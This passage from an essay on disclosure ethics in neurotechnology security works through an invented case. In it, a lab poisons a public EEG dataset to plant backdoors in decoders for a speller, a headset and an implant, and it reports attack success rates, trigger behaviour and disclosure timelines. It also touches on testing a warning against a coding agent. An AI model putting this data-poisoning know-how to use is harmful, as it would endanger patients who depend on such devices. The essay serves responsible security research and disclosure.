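Implants are hard to give up and hard to repair. Schroder and colleagues write that manufacturers design them to run for 12 to 15 years without physical access, and that resetting one may require surgery. They want regulators to require at least one way of updating the software without surgery, and a check that each update is intact. They also want devices to return to an earlier version if an update fails.

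These measures would only partly help against a backdoor. An integrity check confirms that the patient received the file the manufacturer sent, but if the manufacturer trained the decoder on poisoned data, that file contains the backdoor. Going back to an earlier version helps only if that version predates the poisoning. The law firm Cooley points out in *When Thoughts Go Digital* (2026) that updates can also introduce new problems, by accident or on purpose.

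A team that attaches a patient's brain recordings to a report as evidence could expose more about that patient than anyone can currently tell. Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, warn that attackers could store recordings now and learn more from them later, as decoders improve. They cite a study that identified more than fifty kinds of mental process from brain scans archived for other purposes.

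A backdoor in a neural system might also go off without an attacker, because some of the triggers Madhavapeddy describes look like a muscle twitch or mains interference. A team that finds such a backdoor should measure how often normal use sets it off. If that happens even once a day, the device is already unsafe and the team has much less reason to keep quiet.

### What UNESCO asks for

In November 2025, UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which is not legally binding and covers consumer headbands as well as implants. According to a summary by three of UNESCO's national commissions, it calls for comprehensive and uniform cybersecurity standards to protect the integrity, confidentiality and security of data. It also asks governments to ensure that neurotechnology researchers follow rigorous ethical standards, according to Inside Privacy's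 *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*.

Neither summary mentions research on attacks or the disclosure of flaws. A laboratory could reasonably cite the passage on data integrity when it asks a dataset's maintainer to guard against poisoning, but it would need other guidance to decide whom to tell and when to publish.

### An invented case with three systems

Suppose a university laboratory studies a popular public collection of EEG recordings. Outside groups can add recordings, and the maintainer checks only the file format. In a private copy, the laboratory adds poisoned recordings equal to 2% of the data and finds that decoders trained on this copy have a backdoor. The laboratory knows of three systems that use the collection. The figures are invented.

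| System | Users | What the laboratory attacked | Attack success rate | How the owner can replace the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research speller | 12 people with ALS, at home | The speller's own open-source decoder | 88% | Retrain it in about two weeks |
| Consumer gaming headset | 30,000 buyers | A copy rebuilt from the maker's published method | 71% | Send an update through the app |
| Implant in a clinical trial | 10 people who steer a wheelchair with it | A rough copy based on a conference talk | 35% | Test a new decoder, then install it at a clinic visit |

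The laboratory has found no poison in the public version of the collection, though it cannot rule it out.

### Review

Before the study begins, the laboratory gets the university review board's written decision on whether it needs approval. The laboratory also shows the plan to a doctor who treats ALS and to someone who uses a speller, because engineers may misjudge how a week without one would affect a user.

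The laboratory tests the backdoor by playing recorded signals into a spare speller that nobody is wearing. Trying it on one of the 12 speller users would be the most realistic test, but they depend on the device and would gain nothing from it. To find out whether the maintainer's checks would catch poisoned recordings, the laboratory can ask the maintainer to run those checks on a private copy of the collection. It doesn't upload any poisoned recordings to the real one.

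If the system owners dismissed the result because no person was involved, a test on healthy volunteers playing a simple computer game could be worthwhile, with the board's approval and the volunteers' consent. A test on someone in a moving wheelchair would still be very hard to justify, since the same question can be answered with a game.

### Whom to tell first

The laboratory confirms its results on Monday 1 February 2027 and contacts the collection's maintainer that day. The maintainer can pause new contributions and publish digital fingerprints of the existing files, which also protects developers the laboratory does not know about. The laboratory also notifies the speller's research group and the implant trial's sponsor that day, because their users could suffer the most serious harm.

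The headset maker has no security contact, so the laboratory writes to its general address and asks for a private one. The maker may well not reply. The maker of another consumer product, the Mendi neurofeedback headset, "was contacted early" about a flaw but did not respond, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-2671*. If the laboratory has heard nothing by 16 February, it reports the backdoor to CISA.

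The speller group and the implant sponsor receive the trigger because they need it to test their decoders. None of the reports contains a patient's recordings. If the speller group wants to search its logs for the trigger, the laboratory sends a program for the group to run on its own computers. The logs contain private messages as well as brain signals, and the laboratory does not need to see either.

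All of this assumes that nobody has used the attack. If the maintainer discovers that someone has already poisoned the collection, the laboratory should stop timing disclosure to the owners' repair schedules and help issue a public warning within days. The laboratory could still keep the trigger private.

### The speller

The research group should leave the speller on while it retrains the decoder on a version of the collection from before outside groups could contribute. To exploit the backdoor, an attacker would have to poison the collection and then get the trigger into the brain signals of one of the 12 users at home. That is unlikely, whereas turning the speller off would certainly take away the users' main means of communication.

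The group can reduce the remaining danger by asking carers to confirm important answers. Before acting on a decision about treatment or money, for example, a carer could ask the question again with the "yes" and "no" choices swapped. A backdoor that always selects the same position on the screen would then produce contradictory answers.

The group tells the users about the problem in the first week, before it has a fix, because an attacker could change their words. The users decide whether to keep using the speller, and some may prefer to stop. If a user can communicate nearly as well by eye movements, the group could reasonably recommend stopping until the new decoder is ready. It should also recommend this if the logs contain messages that a user denies having written.

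### The headset

An attack on the gaming headset would usually just make someone lose a game. Owners can stop using the headset without much trouble, so a public warning would be useful to them even if the maker never produced a fix. The laboratory schedules the warning for 18 March, 45 days after its first reports, whether or not it receives a reply.

If the maker replied and promised an update on 2 April, an extra two weeks would be reasonable. The laboratory would have to reconsider more seriously if it learned that people were using the headset for something else. A cheap headset that reads imagined movements could attract hobbyists who want to build a speller or control a wheelchair for a relative. They would face the same dangers as the patients but have no doctor to help them, and the maker might not know they existed. The laboratory should then look for them through online user groups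 and include safety advice for them in the warning.

### The implant

The evidence is weakest for the implant, because the laboratory has tested only a rough copy of its decoder. Its 35% success rate may look reassuring, especially if the wheelchair moves only after the decoder gives the same answer three times in a row. If each trial is independent, the chance that three particular trials all give the attacker's answer is

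0.35 × 0.35 × 0.35 ≈ 4%.

But a decoder that classifies a signal every two seconds handles 30 trials a minute. An attacker who kept the trigger present for a minute would have about a 59% chance of getting three such answers in a row. The low success rate is therefore not a good reason for the sponsor to dismiss the report, although the attacker would still need a way to get the trigger into an implant's signals.

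The sponsor can test the real decoder within days. Until it does, the trial's doctors can limit the wheelchair's speed and ask participants to use it only with someone nearby. Nobody should have an implant removed because of an attack that is only a possibility. The doctors should explain the problem to all ten participants, who agreed to join before anyone knew about it. The sponsor also informs the review board and the regulator.

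The sponsor expects to install a new decoder in all ten patients by the end of April. The laboratory agrees to withhold its method until Monday 3 May, just over 90 days after the first report. If the sponsor's test shows that the real decoder does not respond to the trigger, perhaps because doctors retrained it on each patient's own signals, the laboratory no longer needs to withhold the method to protect these patients.

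The decision is harder if the sponsor confirms the backdoor but can replace the decoder only through surgery. The patients might then keep the affected decoder for years. Researchers could justify publishing the method in May, once the speed limit and other safeguards are in place, because other developers need to understand the attack. They could also justify publishing only the attack's measured effect while those ten people depend on the device. The second choice seems better if the method would let an outsider attack the implant without much further work.

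If the sponsor refuses to tell the participants, the laboratory should go to the review board and the regulator. Contacting the participants directly would be a last resort, because the laboratory doesn't know their medical histories and can't tell them whether it is safe to stop using the implant.

### A warning in March, the paper in May

The laboratory now plans to publish a warning on 18 March and the paper on 3 May. In the warning, it names the collection and the versions that accepted outside contributions, and tells developers to retrain on an earlier version. It leaves out the trigger and the method for making poisoned recordings. The safety of the ten implant patients is a good reason to delay publishing the method, but the warning can go out earlier because the 30,000 headset owners can act on it without knowing the method.

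Under this plan, the warning may help attackers find the method. Chainguard found the PHP flaw within hours of a vague hint, and an attacker would have 46 days between the laboratory's warning and its paper. The laboratory can test the draft warning on a coding agent first. If the agent rebuilds the attack, the laboratory could reasonably postpone the warning until May, although the headset owners would then not know about the problem for those 46 days.

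The paper includes the method, all the results, and a program developers can use to compare decoders trained on different versions of the collection. The laboratory deletes the poisoned decoders once the owners finish testing their repairs. It offers the poisoned recordings only to researchers it has approved, partly because the recordings still contain volunteers' brain signals. It keeps the trigger private until the speller, the headset and the implant all have new decoders.

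*NERVE Attacks* (2026) was more open, stating that EEGle was being provided to the community. The laboratory could reasonably do the same with its attack code if all three owners finished their repairs early. The code would then be most useful to developers who had trained on the collection without the laboratory's knowledge and wanted to test their decoders. If any of these developers missed the warning, however, the people using their decoders would be in the most danger from the release.

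### When the maker no longer exists

The laboratory's plan for the implant relies on a sponsor that can answer its email and build a new decoder. Kohno and colleagues devised a dilemma in which no such company exists because the manufacturer has gone bankrupt. It made the only implant of its kind, which extends patients' lives by ten years on average. About 85,000 people in the United States have the device, and doctors are still implanting the leftover stock. Researchers then find a flaw that could seriously harm patients and that nobody can patch.

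The researchers must tell either everyone or no one about the flaw. They know that nobody will ever exploit it, even if it becomes public, and that the security field has nothing to learn from it. Under these assumptions, the usual arguments for secrecy and for disclosure do not apply, because secrecy would not stop any attacks and disclosure would not lead to any repairs.

The news itself could still harm patients. If only 1% of the American patients gave up the device because of it, and each lost the full ten years, they would lose 8,500 years of life in total. A consequentialist would therefore probably stay silent, while someone who thinks patients have a right to know what is in their bodies would disclose the flaw anyway.

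The case for disclosure is stronger for people who have not yet had the operation, because they can still refuse it. But doctors could tell them, without mentioning this flaw, that the manufacturer has closed and nobody can repair the software. That probably matters more than the flaw itself to someone deciding whether to have the implant, since it also applies to any flaws that researchers find later.

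In practice, researchers never know that the chance of an attack is zero. When there is some risk, patients may benefit from a warning, for example if their doctors can switch off the implant's wireless connection. Researchers can tell the regulator and the patients' doctors before telling anyone else.

Second Sight's Argus II, an implant that gave some blind people a crude form of vision, is a real example of a device left without support. More than 350 people received it, and the company began phasing it out in 2019 (Fierce Biotech, *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'*). One user, Barbara Campbell, was changing trains in a New York subway station when her implant beeped and shut down, ending her artificial vision (Science Friday). Another user, Ross Doerr, said the company contacted none of its patients after it got into financial trouble in 2020 (Patient Safety Learning, *Bionic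 eyes*).

The Argus II users lost support for their implants, and none of these accounts involves a security flaw. But Doerr's complaint suggests a practical problem that Kohno's dilemma leaves out. Researchers may have no way to reach the patients. There were about 350 Argus II users, so the hospitals that did the operations could probably have contacted most of them privately before any public announcement. Contacting 85,000 people privately would be much harder, and a public notice might be the only way to reach many of them.

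In *Your eyes will be discontinued*, Sandberg asks what responsibility a company has for devices that become part of people. The sponsor in the invented trial could meet some of this responsibility, while it still has money and staff, by leaving the decoder's code, the training recordings and an up-to-date list of participants with the hospital running the trial, and paying someone there to maintain them. If the sponsor later closed, the hospital could at least warn all ten patients and might be able to retrain their decoders.
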